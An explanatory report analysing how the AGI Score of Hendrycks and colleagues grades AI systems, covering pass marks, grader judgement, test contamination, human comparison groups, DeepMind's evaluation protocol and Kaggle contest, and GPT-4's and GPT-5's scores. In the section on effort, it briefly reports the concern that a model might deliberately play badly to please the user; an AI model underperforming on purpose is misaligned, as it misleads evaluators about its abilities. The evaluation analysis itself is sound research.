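Hendrycks and colleagues label some of these marks human-level, including the one for LogiQA 2.0 and both for LibriSpeech. Others, such as the 80% mark for SPACE, are round numbers with no human result beside them, and can be easier than they look. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that people average 88.9% on a subset of SPACE (Khoja also co-authored the framework). If the subset is typical, a system could pass while doing clearly worse than the average person.

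When a pass mark is sufficient but not necessary, a score below it does not settle whether a system has the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say that a system must reach 95% on GSM8K, so a grader could still use other evidence to award the points to a model that gets 94%.

### Exams, percentiles and partial credit

For academic knowledge, Hendrycks and colleagues rely mostly on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary school pupils take for university credit. The top grade is 5, and a pupil who gets it is often at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher. A system earns 1 point for science if it gets a 5 in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2 points if it gets a 5 in at least two. Physics counts only if the system gets a 5 on both of its exams. The same two-subject cap applies to social science, which has five subjects, and to history, which has four.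 A system therefore needs a 5 in only six of the twelve subjects to earn all 6 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues cap the credit because they want to test for appreciable knowledge, not knowledge of every subject, which is reasonable when few educated adults could pass all twelve exams. But a system with top grades in microeconomics and macroeconomics gets full marks for social science, even if it knows no psychology or geography. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, counts it as a strength of the CHC-based definition that a system cannot pass by excelling on a favourable subset. That is true of the ten domains as a set, but within some of them the capped rules let a system do well by excelling on a few subjects.

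A score of 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, earns all 3 points for writing, which cover sentences, paragraphs and essays.

Induction is the one ability that Hendrycks and colleagues score by percentile. They use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which each problem is a grid of patterns with a piece missing. They have two private sets of these problems, and each set exists both as images and as verbal descriptions. They average the system's percentile on the two sets and convert the average, p, into points:

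- p below 50: 0 points
- p from 50 up to 90: 1 point
- p of 90 or above: 2 points

Induction is worth up to 4 points, 2 for text and 2 for images. A system at the 45th percentile on one of a format's two sets and the 95th on the other would average 70 and get 1 point for that format.

Hendrycks and colleagues score visual perception on five tasks: recognising images, captioning images, spotting what is odd in an image, captioning short clips and judging whether a clip is plausible. A system proficient at one of them gets 2 points, and a system proficient at all five gets 4. They list no score in between, so a system that can do four presumably gets 2. For image and video generation they award a point for each of three tasks, but a system gets the 2 points for visual reasoning only if it can do every task listed.

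### Points that depend on the grader

Much of the score has no numerical mark. Of the 90 points outside long-term memory storage, 27 have only a description and some example questions. Another 15 go to any system that matches a typical well-educated adult, with no figure for how well such an adult does. These 15 are all 10 points for Speed, where time that a model spends "thinking" counts against it, and five of the six points for fluency. (The sixth fluency point goes to naming objects quickly, which does have a number. It comes from the Stroop task, a test of how much a conflicting word slows someone down when naming a colour, and the slowdown must be less than 90 milliseconds.)

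Many of the 27 points are for questions with clear right answers. Anyone can check whether a system put the nonsense words "Fleep, Zorp, Glim" in alphabetical order, or found all the typos in a document. Probability and calculus, worth 4 points, have textbook problems with solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how many such questions to ask or how many the system must get right. A grader who asks five calculus problems and accepts four right answers applies a different standard from one who asks 50 and requires 45.

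Other items depend on the grader's judgment. A system earns 2 points for saying sentences such as "Wait, you mean the tickets were free this whole time?" in a natural, non-robotic voice. It earns another point for holding a conversation without long delays or excessive interruptions, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify what counts as a long delay. In another test, the system says that it has spilled coffee on its shirt, then repeats this with a sigh in the middle, and the grader decides whether the sigh is good enough.

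### GPT-5's 7 points for On-the-Spot Reasoning

On-the-Spot Reasoning is a good domain to follow item by item because every part of it has a number. GPT-4 scored 0 of 10 points, and GPT-5 scored 7.

| Ability | What earns the points | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 (sufficient) | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | Percentile on Raven's matrices, as text and as images | 2 of 4 |
| Theory of mind | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench (both necessary) | 2 of 2 |
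| Planning | 90% on Natural Plan and on PlanBench Blocksworld (both necessary) | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptation | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (sufficient) | 0 of 1 |

In one deduction example, Mark either went to the gym last night or visited his teacher Tony. If Mark drove, he did not go to the gym, and he would visit Tony only if they had an appointment. They had no appointment, so he did not visit Tony. He therefore went to the gym and did not drive. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 both points for deduction but do not publish its score on LogiQA 2.0.

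They also don't say how GPT-5's 2 points for induction split between text and images. Khoja and Hiscott write that models do worse than most people on Raven's problems shown as images, but score 15 to 40 points better on text descriptions of the same problems, which puts them ahead of most people. A result below the 50th percentile earns nothing, so GPT-5 probably got 2 points for text and 0 for images.

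Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the weakness is in vision rather than reasoning. They also mention an engineer who enlarged some puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Models did much worse on the larger versions, although the logic was the same. If Khoja and Hiscott are right, GPT-5 lost 2 points in the reasoning domain because of a problem with its vision, which also lowered its Visual Processing score. Hendrycks and colleagues test both formats to avoid favouring either, but as a result one weakness lowers the scores in two domains.

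GPT-5 must have cleared both marks for theory of mind, since both are necessary. This was a large improvement on the models of 2023, which Kim and colleagues found to score more than 70% below people on average. Neither mark is sufficient, so the 2 points also depend on the graders' judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not describe what else the graders looked at.

One planning example is to schedule a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so each travel day has to count for both cities. The traveller spends days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, 7 to 10 in London and 10 to 14 in Bucharest. PlanBench Blocksworld, the other planning benchmark, involves moving stacked blocks from one arrangement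 to another. GPT-5 got the point for planning.

GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation. In the card-sorting test, the hidden rule changes without warning, so the player has to notice that the old rule has stopped working and find a new one. Hendrycks and colleagues do not give GPT-5's number of errors, so a reader cannot tell whether it made 16 or 60.

### Cliffs at the pass marks

Pass marks give no credit for progress below them, and a small improvement that crosses one can raise the score sharply. On the SPACE subset, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and 70.8% for GPT-5. Both results are below the 80% pass mark, so the improvement of 27 percentage points adds nothing to the AGI Score. A later model that went from 79% to 81% would gain 2 points on the AGI Score if it had already passed the other four visual reasoning benchmarks.

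The largest jump in score of this kind is for hallucinations, where 4 points depend on one pass mark. Khoja and Hiscott say that GPT-5 invents answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA questions, against a limit of 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues list no partial credit, so a model that invented 6% of its answers would get the same zero as GPT-5. Khoja and Hiscott add that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinate far less often than OpenAI's, but still more often than people do. The gap between Claude and OpenAI's models could matter a great deal to users without changing the score.

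The marks are also less exact than their decimals suggest. Chen and colleagues give two human results for the same students on ToMBench, 85.4% when they average over the eight types of task and 86.1% when they average over categories of mental state. Either would have served as the mark. For FANToM, student volunteers answered 32 sets of questions, and 87.5% is what 28 right out of 32 would give. If that is where the figure comes from, a single extra mistake would have lowered the mark to 84.4%, and the standard error is about 6 points:

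√(0.875 × 0.125 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.058

A model that scores 86% on FANToM may well be as good as the students, but it gets no points for theory of mind.

Language models often vary their answers from one run to the next, so a model close to a pass mark will pass on some runs and fail on others. A grader can spot this by running the test again, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how many runs to do or whether to count the best result or the average. Publishing the raw results next to the points would show readers how far each result was from the pass mark.

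### Test questions in the training data

AI companies sometimes train models on data that is very similar or identical to the test questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as "juicing" the numbers. Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, can also happen unintentionally. For example, psychologists published the standard tests of theory of mind long before language models existed, so those tests may be in the models' training data.

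In tests by Chen and colleagues, one version of GPT-4 beat the students on false-belief stories, although it scored 75.3% to their 85.4% over all eight types of task. In these stories, somebody typically moves an object while another character is out of the room, and the question is what the absent character believes. Chen and colleagues think the model had learned from the many existing examples, which follow a strict template.

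The usual symptom is that scores fall sharply after a trivial change to the test. In 2023 some researchers reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief stories, but others then showed that performance dropped sharply when they changed small details. Chen and colleagues mention the comparison with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

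Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to test for memorisation by rephrasing questions or asking similar but distinct ones. This is good advice for catching the crudest kind of memorisation, but they do not say how many questions to reword or how large a drop in score is too large. Suppose a model gets 97% on GSM8K and 92% on a reworded version. Some of the drop may be due to memorised answers and some to clumsy rewording, so one grader could award the 2 points while another withheld them.

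New questions protect better against contamination, but only for a while. Chen and colleagues wrote all of theirs from scratch, and in February 2024 they said they would release them. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its training data may have included the questions. The private sets of Raven's problems avoid this risk because companies have never seen them. But outside graders cannot use the private sets either, so anyone who wants to check GPT-5's 2 points for induction has to find other problems and compare the results with different norms.

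### Solving the dataset without having the ability

Even a model that has never seen the test questions may do well on them for the wrong reasons, or because they cover only the easy part of an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this and define each ability by a description of the task. They usually treat success on datasets as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a system that solves all their examples has not necessarily solved the task. They therefore expect their definition to age better than automatic tests.

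FANToM tests whether a model can consistently track who knows what in a conversation. In one example, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away her friends discuss Linda's new golden retriever. The model is given the whole conversation, including the breed, and asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is. Kim and colleagues asked about the same missing information in six ways, including an open question, a choice between two answers, a request to list everyone who knows, and a yes-or-no question about each person. Anyone who can work out who knows what should get all of them right, so Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it gets some right and others wrong.

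They also trained a model on some of the conversations and tested it on new topics. It did better than people on individual types of question but much worse at getting every type right for the same piece of information. Hendrycks and colleagues set a pass mark of 87.5% accuracy on FANToM but don't say whether this means accuracy on one type of question or on whole sets. A model could easily reach the mark on the first measure and miss it on the second.

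Some of the other benchmarks also fit their task loosely. The description of speech recognition mentions pub noise, traffic and several people talking at once, but LibriSpeech consists of audiobook recordings. On SimpleQA, a model that declined every question would invent nothing and so meet the 5% limit. That mark is necessary but not sufficient, which leaves a sensible grader free to refuse the points. The grader has less room to object where the mark is sufficient, as with GSM8K. Its word problems rarely require dividing 15,267 by 721, one of the example questions for rudimentary arithmetic, yet the GSM8K result earns the point for rudimentary arithmetic as well.

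*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates two uses of a benchmark score that are easy to confuse, description and prediction. A score of 96% on GSM8K describes how a model did on those questions, and the description is accurate if the grading was correct. Using the score to predict that the model can do arithmetic problems in general requires further evidence from new problems of the kind the claim covers. The robustness checks are supposed to supply that evidence, so it is more serious that Hendrycks and colleagues leave them undefined.

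*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition does not state whether a system must show an ability without being asked, or whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. A model might correctly say that Kailey does not know the dog's breed, but when helping Kailey write a message to Linda, it might mention the golden retriever as though Kailey had heard about it. Almost every task in the test battery outside long-term memory storage is a direct request, so a grader would not normally discover this failure.

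### Benchmarks that most models pass

Many older tests are now too easy for AI models. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replaced three widely used benchmarks in version 4.0 of its index because the top models had largely mastered them. When a benchmark is saturated, all the leading models score near the top and the differences between their scores mean little.

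Saturation is a bigger problem for a ranking than for a pass mark. If every leading model scores above 95% on GSM8K, they may all be able to do school arithmetic, in which case the pass mark has worked as intended. But old benchmarks have had more time to get into training data, and the list includes ImageNet (labelled photographs, 2009), LibriSpeech (2015) and LAMBADA (2016). A pass on one of these is weaker evidence of ability for a model trained in 2026 than for one trained a few years after the benchmark came out.

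Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by telling graders to use the best tests available at the time. The definition can then outlast any single benchmark, which is an advantage over a fixed test suite, but scores from different years may not be comparable. If a grader in 2027 replaces GSM8K with a harder set of problems, an unchanged model could lose 2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say who decides which test is best, or whether graders should retest older models on the new one.

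### Graders who disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their tests vary in precision, but they think the descriptions and examples are clear enough for people to grade systems themselves. Different graders may give the same system different AGI Scores, and readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. People who grade a model themselves don't have to rely on the company's claims about it, and they can ask questions the company did not prepare for.

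Readers can judge a grader only if they can see what the grader did. Hendrycks and colleagues publish the points that GPT-4 and GPT-5 got for each narrow ability and give the two totals on the project's website. They do not publish the systems' answers, most of the benchmark scores, or the number of questions they asked. For example, GPT-5 got 2 of the 3 points for voice, which fits a pass for natural speech and a fail for conversation. Readers who find its pauses acceptable can't check the grade because they have no recordings to listen to.

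They also do not report how far independent graders agree, which is standard information for tests that people score by hand. One common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders mark the same 50 items pass or fail and agree on 40 of them, or 80%. If each grader passes 60% of the items, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and here it is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. Nobody can do this calculation for the AGI Score, because it requires at least two sets of grades for the same model.

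Chen and colleagues avoided the issue in ToMBench by using multiple-choice questions, partly because manual scoring can be inconsistent and biased. They still had to check that people agreed on the right answers. One researcher answered the questions another had written, the two discussed any disagreements, and a third joined in if they could not settle them. Final agreement was 99.4%. That is higher than independent graders would have managed, because it was measured after discussion, but readers can still assess it. Multiple choice would not work for judging a voice or a drawing, though two people could still grade each one separately.

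Graders also have to choose the system's settings. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the system sets how long it thinks about each question. Forcing it to think longer would probably raise its reasoning score and lower its speed score, which could change its total.

Agreement between graders would not show that the tests measure the right thing. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* explains that getting the same result on repeated testing is evidence that a score is stable, not that it measures a particular ability. Two graders could agree that a model passed LogiQA 2.0 and both be wrong about its ability to deduce. But low agreement would be enough to make the total unreliable. If two graders disagreed about a quarter of the 27 points that have no pass mark, and the same grader was always the more generous one, their scores for one model would differ by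 almost 7 points.

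## Choosing the people against whom AI is compared

On the AGI Score, a system earns points for theory of mind by matching university students, and for induction by ranking high enough among people who took Raven's matrices. The same answers could earn more or fewer points if different people had taken those tests.

In this invented example, an AI system scores 74 out of 100 on a reasoning test. Adults in general average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, adults who finished secondary school average 63 with a standard deviation of 9, and university graduates average 68 with a standard deviation of 8. Each group's scores follow a bell curve. The last column applies the AGI Score's rule for Raven's matrices, which gives 2 points for a score at or above the 90th percentile and 1 point for a score from the 50th percentile up to the 90th.

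| Comparison group | Standard deviations above average | Percentile | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | (74 − 60) ÷ 10 = 1.40 | 92nd | 2 |
| Adults who finished secondary school | (74 − 63) ÷ 9 = 1.22 | 89th | 1 |
| University graduates | (74 − 68) ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 77th | 1 |

Which row to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone asking whether the system reasons better than most people needs the first row, while an employer who hires only graduates needs the last.

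### Which people count

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult", meaning someone proficient across the tested areas, with or without a college degree. This avoids treating a diploma as proof of ability, but it makes the reference population hard to find. A researcher can draw a random sample of graduates, but has to test adults to find those who are proficient across the tested areas, and people chosen for doing well on a test will set a high standard on it.

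In practice the "well-educated adult" is several different groups. The AP exams compare a system with American secondary school pupils who chose to take a course in the subject. The theory of mind marks come from university students. Two points in the AGI Score can therefore represent different levels of human ability, though they count equally in the total.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to learn how a system will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually gain by adulthood and through schooling. These aims partly conflict, because the education requirement excludes many people from the lower part of the range.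 Burnell and colleagues also don't say which country the sample should represent, although the share of adults who finished secondary school varies a lot between countries.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), an earlier Google DeepMind framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, compares a system with adults who have the skill in question. A system is "Emerging" if it equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person, "Competent" from the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" from the 90th, "Virtuoso" from the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. To reach one of these levels of AGI, it must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks.

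Restricting the comparison to skilled adults helps avoid inflated scores on rare skills. Most adults in the world cannot read Finnish, so a system that knew twenty Finnish words would beat the median adult at reading it. But the evaluator has to decide who counts as skilled. An average club chess player may be an "Expert" compared with everyone who knows the rules, but not even "Competent" compared with tournament players.

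The OECD's AI Capability Indicators use written descriptions instead of percentiles. The five levels on each scale describe what a system can do, and the top level represents full human ability. Policymakers can understand a description more easily than a percentile, and the OECD does not have to test thousands of people. But the descriptions don't specify what share of people could do the same, and experts may disagree about whether a system fits a description.

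### DeepMind's three-stage protocol

Burnell and colleagues argue that existing frameworks lack robust comparisons with human performance. In their three-stage protocol, evaluators test the system, give people the same tasks, and place the system in the distribution of human scores.

In the first stage, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. Each task should target one ability, so that a failure points to a specific weakness. The tasks should be kept private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, and others should test the limits of human ability. The format should vary, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. A reasoning test with only multiple-choice questions, for instance, also rewards skill at eliminating wrong answers.

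In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and the same worked examples if the system had any.

Burnell and colleagues don't say how large the sample should be, but the precision of a percentile depends on it. If a system scores higher than 92 of 100 people, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100), or about 2.7 percentile points, so an evaluator could not be confident that the system had passed the 90th percentile. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 740 people. Percentiles near the top are harder to estimate, since only about one person in a sample of 100 would score above the 99th. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

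The rule about tools is hard to follow. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, and the model may not be separable from its search tools and other software. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this makes a system's measured intelligence depend on its harness, the software around the model, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of search ability if the system looks the events up on the internet. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to decide case by case, but at the least they want people to have the same tools as the system. Even then, a test that gives both sides a search engine measures something different from a test that gives it to neither.

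In the third stage, the evaluator calculates what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. This requires a single score per faculty for every person and system. The simplest way to get that score is to combine the results of all the tasks in the faculty. Burnell and colleagues also suggest item response theory, a statistical method that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

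According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want to scrutinize it further because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

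A definition of human-level AI that requires above-median scores on all ten faculties sets a standard that few people meet. If scores on the ten faculties followed a bell curve and every pair correlated at 0.6, roughly the average for CHC's broad abilities, only about 13% of people would meet it.

Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to report the uncertainty of each score. Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between runs by running a system many times from a fresh start and averaging the results. They can't do this with people, who remember the questions and improve with practice.

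### The Kaggle contest

Google DeepMind offered its $200,000 in prizes for new tests through a public contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, with one track for each of the five faculties that lacked good tests. Entrants could submit tests from March 17 to April 16, 2026. According to Burnell and Kelly, the two best entries in each track would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each. Entrants could run their tests on a range of leading models using Kaggle's Community Benchmarks platform.

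Kaggle employees Kang and Aaron (2026) described the contest in a talk, *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, while it was still running. They said that judging innovation and creativity still requires human experts, and that getting the experts to agree takes work.

The results came out on June 1. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, on nocode.tech, reports that the company Eros GenAI won one of the $25,000 prizes for GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The headline refers to another winning entry, which commenters on the forum Hacker News said was transparently AI-generated. The article is an opinion piece on a site about software tools, and its only evidence for this claim is the commenters' impressions. Even if the entry was AI-generated, its test could still be sound.

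*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is a track prize winner's detailed account of *Turn Bench*, a set of simple turn-based games for testing executive functions. The set has two families of games. In one, the Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may need to change strategy.

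Some models reasoned badly from the start. Others recognised that the goal had changed but did not switch to the right strategy. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and it kept building even after calling this a critical mistake.

The Battle Games are a simplified version of Pokémon battles, with three creatures on each side and a hidden chart of which types beat which. Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model, found an ideal matchup on its third turn but then went back to trying its other creatures. By about turn 13, when it settled on a choice, the chart had reversed, and it kept making poor trades without exploring other matchups. The designer interprets this as a lack of working memory and flexibility.

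Five people tried the games and found them trivial. This suggests that people do much better than the models that failed, but five testers are too few to place a system on a human distribution. Even if only 55% of adults could win easily, five randomly chosen adults would all do so about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The designer does not say that the testers were chosen at random. The designer also warns that nobody has shown that success in Turn Bench predicts success in practical work, or that the results hold up when the prompts change.

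Another entry scored models against a program's solutions instead of people's. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account of a test in the executive functions track, describes asking models to schedule employees' shifts. The program calculates the best possible schedule, and each model gets a score from 0 to 100 according to how close it comes. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots to fill. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 100, 98.9 and 53.8.

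These scores show where planning breaks down, and nobody can dispute the answer key. But they don't show whether 53.8 on the large problems is a human-level score. A manager filling thousands of slots by hand might do considerably worse, so an apparent weakness in the model could be a superhuman result.

The contest helped mainly with the first stage of the protocol. In their announcement, Burnell and Kelly asked entrants for tests to run on models, but not for results from a representative sample of people. The contest also conflicted with the requirement that tests stay private. Kang and Aaron said that Kaggle wanted open-source results from its contests so that others could learn from them and build on them, and anyone can play the Turn Bench games online. This problem affects the scheduling test less, because its program can generate new schedules whenever an evaluator needs them.

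### Effort, instructions and time

Human scores can be wrong even when researchers choose the right people. Participants who don't care about the result may answer at random, which makes an AI system look better than it is. Suppose attentive people average 70 on a multiple-choice test with a standard deviation of 10. A system that scores 66 is at the 34th percentile among them. If one participant in four guesses every answer and scores around 25, the system beats all the guessers, and its percentile in the whole sample rises to 51, just above the median.

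Researchers can pay participants for correct answers or insert easy questions to catch guessers. But if they remove too many people for poor answers, they also lose some who tried and found the test hard, and the remaining sample performs better on the test than the population it should represent.

Effort is also a problem when testing models. Turn Bench raises the concern that a model might deliberately play badly, perhaps to please or entertain the user, and mentions viral posts in which models did better when the prompt threatened dire consequences for failure. A score then reflects both a model's ability and how well the prompt brings it out, so Turn Bench suggests testing models with many prompts and reporting the range of results.

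Giving people and models the same instructions does not guarantee a fair comparison. An evaluator might rewrite a prompt twenty times until a model understands the task, then give the final version to people who see it once and might misunderstand wording that suits the model. Conversely, instructions written for people can leave out conventions that a model does not follow, such as the form the answer should take.

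Software settings also affect the comparison between people and AI. Kang and Aaron described a benchmark that Kaggle had published with one AI company. A competitor of that company reran it and got substantially better results for its own model. The competitor had used compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a long exchange so that the model can keep working, while Kaggle had not turned it on for any model. A person's score could have fallen between the two results, though neither test was dishonest.

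Time limits affect people and AI systems differently. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a coloured-grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second version, ARC-AGI-2. A limit of two minutes per question would therefore give most people enough time for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but many would fail ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that they could otherwise solve. Without a limit, 100 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would take a person more than eight hours, and tiredness would probably lower the scores.

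Researchers can divide a long test among many people, but then they have to decide how to combine the results. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that ordinary people average 60% on ARC-AGI-2, but that each task has been solved by at least two people within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes all the tasks as solvable by people with no prior training, which is true of people as a group but not of the typical person. A system that scored 80% would be well above the average person and still fail tasks that some untrained people can solve, so it could be called superhuman or subhuman depending on which comparison is used.

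### Tests that are too easy or too hard for people

Percentiles work badly when nearly everyone gets full marks. If 95% of people score 100 on a test and a system scores 99, the system is at or below the 5th percentile, even though it made only one mistake in a hundred. That mistake may matter if the task is reading a medicine label, but a percentile would make it look like a severe cognitive weakness.

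In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of this kind, with 544 prompts that check whether models can answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). People would make mistakes on it too. Someone who answers such questions correctly 99% of the time would miss about five of the 544 and have less than a 1% chance of a perfect score. To judge whether an AI system is as reliable as a person, evaluators would need to measure people's mistakes as well.

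At the other end, a system can do better than everyone in the sample. A percentile cannot rise above 100, so it is the same for a system slightly better than the best person and for one a hundred times better. Evaluators can use standard deviations instead, but the invented reasoning test has no questions hard enough to separate systems that get a perfect score of 100, which is only four standard deviations above the average adult's score. A sample of a few hundred people is also too small to show how rare such a score would be.

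Competitions between AI models have no fixed ceiling, because a better model can always beat the current best. Kaggle ranks models this way at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, with ratings like those used for chess players. Kang and Aaron said the poker comparison took about 400,000 hands to reach statistical significance. A person playing one hand a minute would need more than 6,600 hours to play that many.

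## The published scores: GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues have graded two systems, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The table gives the points out of 10 for each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Where GPT-5 gained points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | Culture 1 |
| Reading and Writing Ability | 6 | 10 | 4 | English usage 2, letters 1, reading 1 |
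| Mathematical Ability | 4 | 10 | 6 | Geometry 2, calculus 2, algebra 1, probability 1 |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 | Deduction 2, induction 2, theory of mind 2, planning 1 |
| Working Memory | 2 | 4 | 2 | Images 1, links between words, images and sounds 1 |
| Long-Term Memory Storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Visual Processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | Perception 2, generation 2 |
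| Auditory Processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | Transcribing speech 4, voice 2 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** | |

The first version of the paper gives GPT-5 58%. Its summary table lists 5 points for Working Memory, but the detailed table for that domain lists 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining them, a total of 4. The project's website gives 57%, so Hendrycks and colleagues most likely corrected the sum rather than regrading the model.

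### Where the 30 points came from

The On-the-Spot Reasoning score rose most. GPT-4 struggled with simple logic puzzles, while GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it can work through a problem in steps before answering. This probably helped in mathematics too. GPT-4 had full marks for arithmetic and half marks for algebra and probability, because it could solve school-level problems but not competition or university ones. It had no points for geometry or calculus. GPT-5 got full marks in all five areas.

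Hendrycks and colleagues trace the points GPT-4 lost in reading and writing to three weaknesses. GPT-4 received text as tokens, not letters, so it had trouble with questions such as how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry". It also had trouble reading long documents and proofreading carefully because it had a small context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) and an imprecise working memory.

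GPT-4, as Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, could not process images or sound. GPT-5 could, which accounts for its 10 points in Visual and Auditory Processing. Including the 2 points it gained in Working Memory, 12 of the 30 points separating the two models depend on images and sound. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between them, could already answer questions about images, but nobody has published a total score for it.

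GPT-5's new auditory and visual abilities were uneven. It got full marks for transcribing speech but none for auditory working memory, which a tester might check by playing a set of voices and asking whether another voice was among them. Full marks for visual perception require proficiency at all five tasks, including judging whether a video is physically plausible, for which the pass mark is 85% on a benchmark called IntPhys 2. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance on this benchmark in 2025, so GPT-5 could not have got more than 2 of the 4 points, however well it recognised photographs.

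Khoja and Hiscott list GPT-5's main improvements as image support, audio support, a much larger context window and mathematical skill. They leave out reasoning, which has the biggest gain in the table. The effect of the larger context window is harder to see in the table. It would have helped with long documents, proofreading and perhaps long videos, which are worth 1 point each.

### The rows that did not move

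Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage, because neither kept what it learned from one session to the next. In long-term memory retrieval, both got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. GPT-4 worked only in text, so it probably missed the fluency points for sketching and for naming pictures quickly.

Both models read, write and calculate fast enough to earn 3 points in Speed. The other seven tests often involve images, sounds or a mouse pointer. GPT-4 could not attempt many of them. GPT-5 could, but it was too slow to earn more points.

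Some of GPT-5's slowness may be due to the "Auto" setting, since Khoja and Hiscott say the model sometimes reasons at length about tasks that hardly need it. OpenAI could probably gain a few points for Speed by changing when the system reasons at length, without training a new model.

### How exact the total is

Hendrycks and colleagues publish no error bars. They award points in steps, mostly of 1 or 2, so one close scoring decision can move the total by a point or more.

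None of the GPT-5 results that Khoja and Hiscott report was close to its pass mark. On MindCube, one of the tests for sense of location, GPT-5 scored 59.7% against a pass mark of over 90%. It also missed by wide margins the marks for visual reasoning and for avoiding invented facts. Any close results are therefore probably among the unpublished ones, which account for most of the points GPT-5 got.

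Suppose that four items were close:

- theory of mind, where GPT-5 got 2 points
- induction from text, where it probably got 2 and would have got 1 below the 90th percentile
- adaptation, where it missed 1 point
- natural conversation, where it probably missed 1 point.

Losing the first two would have brought its total down to 54, and gaining the last two would have raised it to 59. If each of the four was a coin toss, independent of the others, the standard deviation of the total would be

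√((2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) ÷ 4) ≈ 1.3 points

The total would move most if all the errors went in the same direction. Three flipped 2-point items would move it by 6 points, and four would move it by 8, from 57 to 49 or 65. Errors in the same direction are quite plausible, because a lenient grader will be lenient on many items, and a model that misreads images will lose points in several domains.

This kind of error would not erase GPT-5's lead over GPT-4. Even if GPT-4's score were 8 points too low and GPT-5's 8 points too high, GPT-5 would still be 14 points ahead. But if two models scored 57% and 61%, a reader could not tell which was better. These estimates also assume equal weights, and other ways of totalling the same results would give different numbers.

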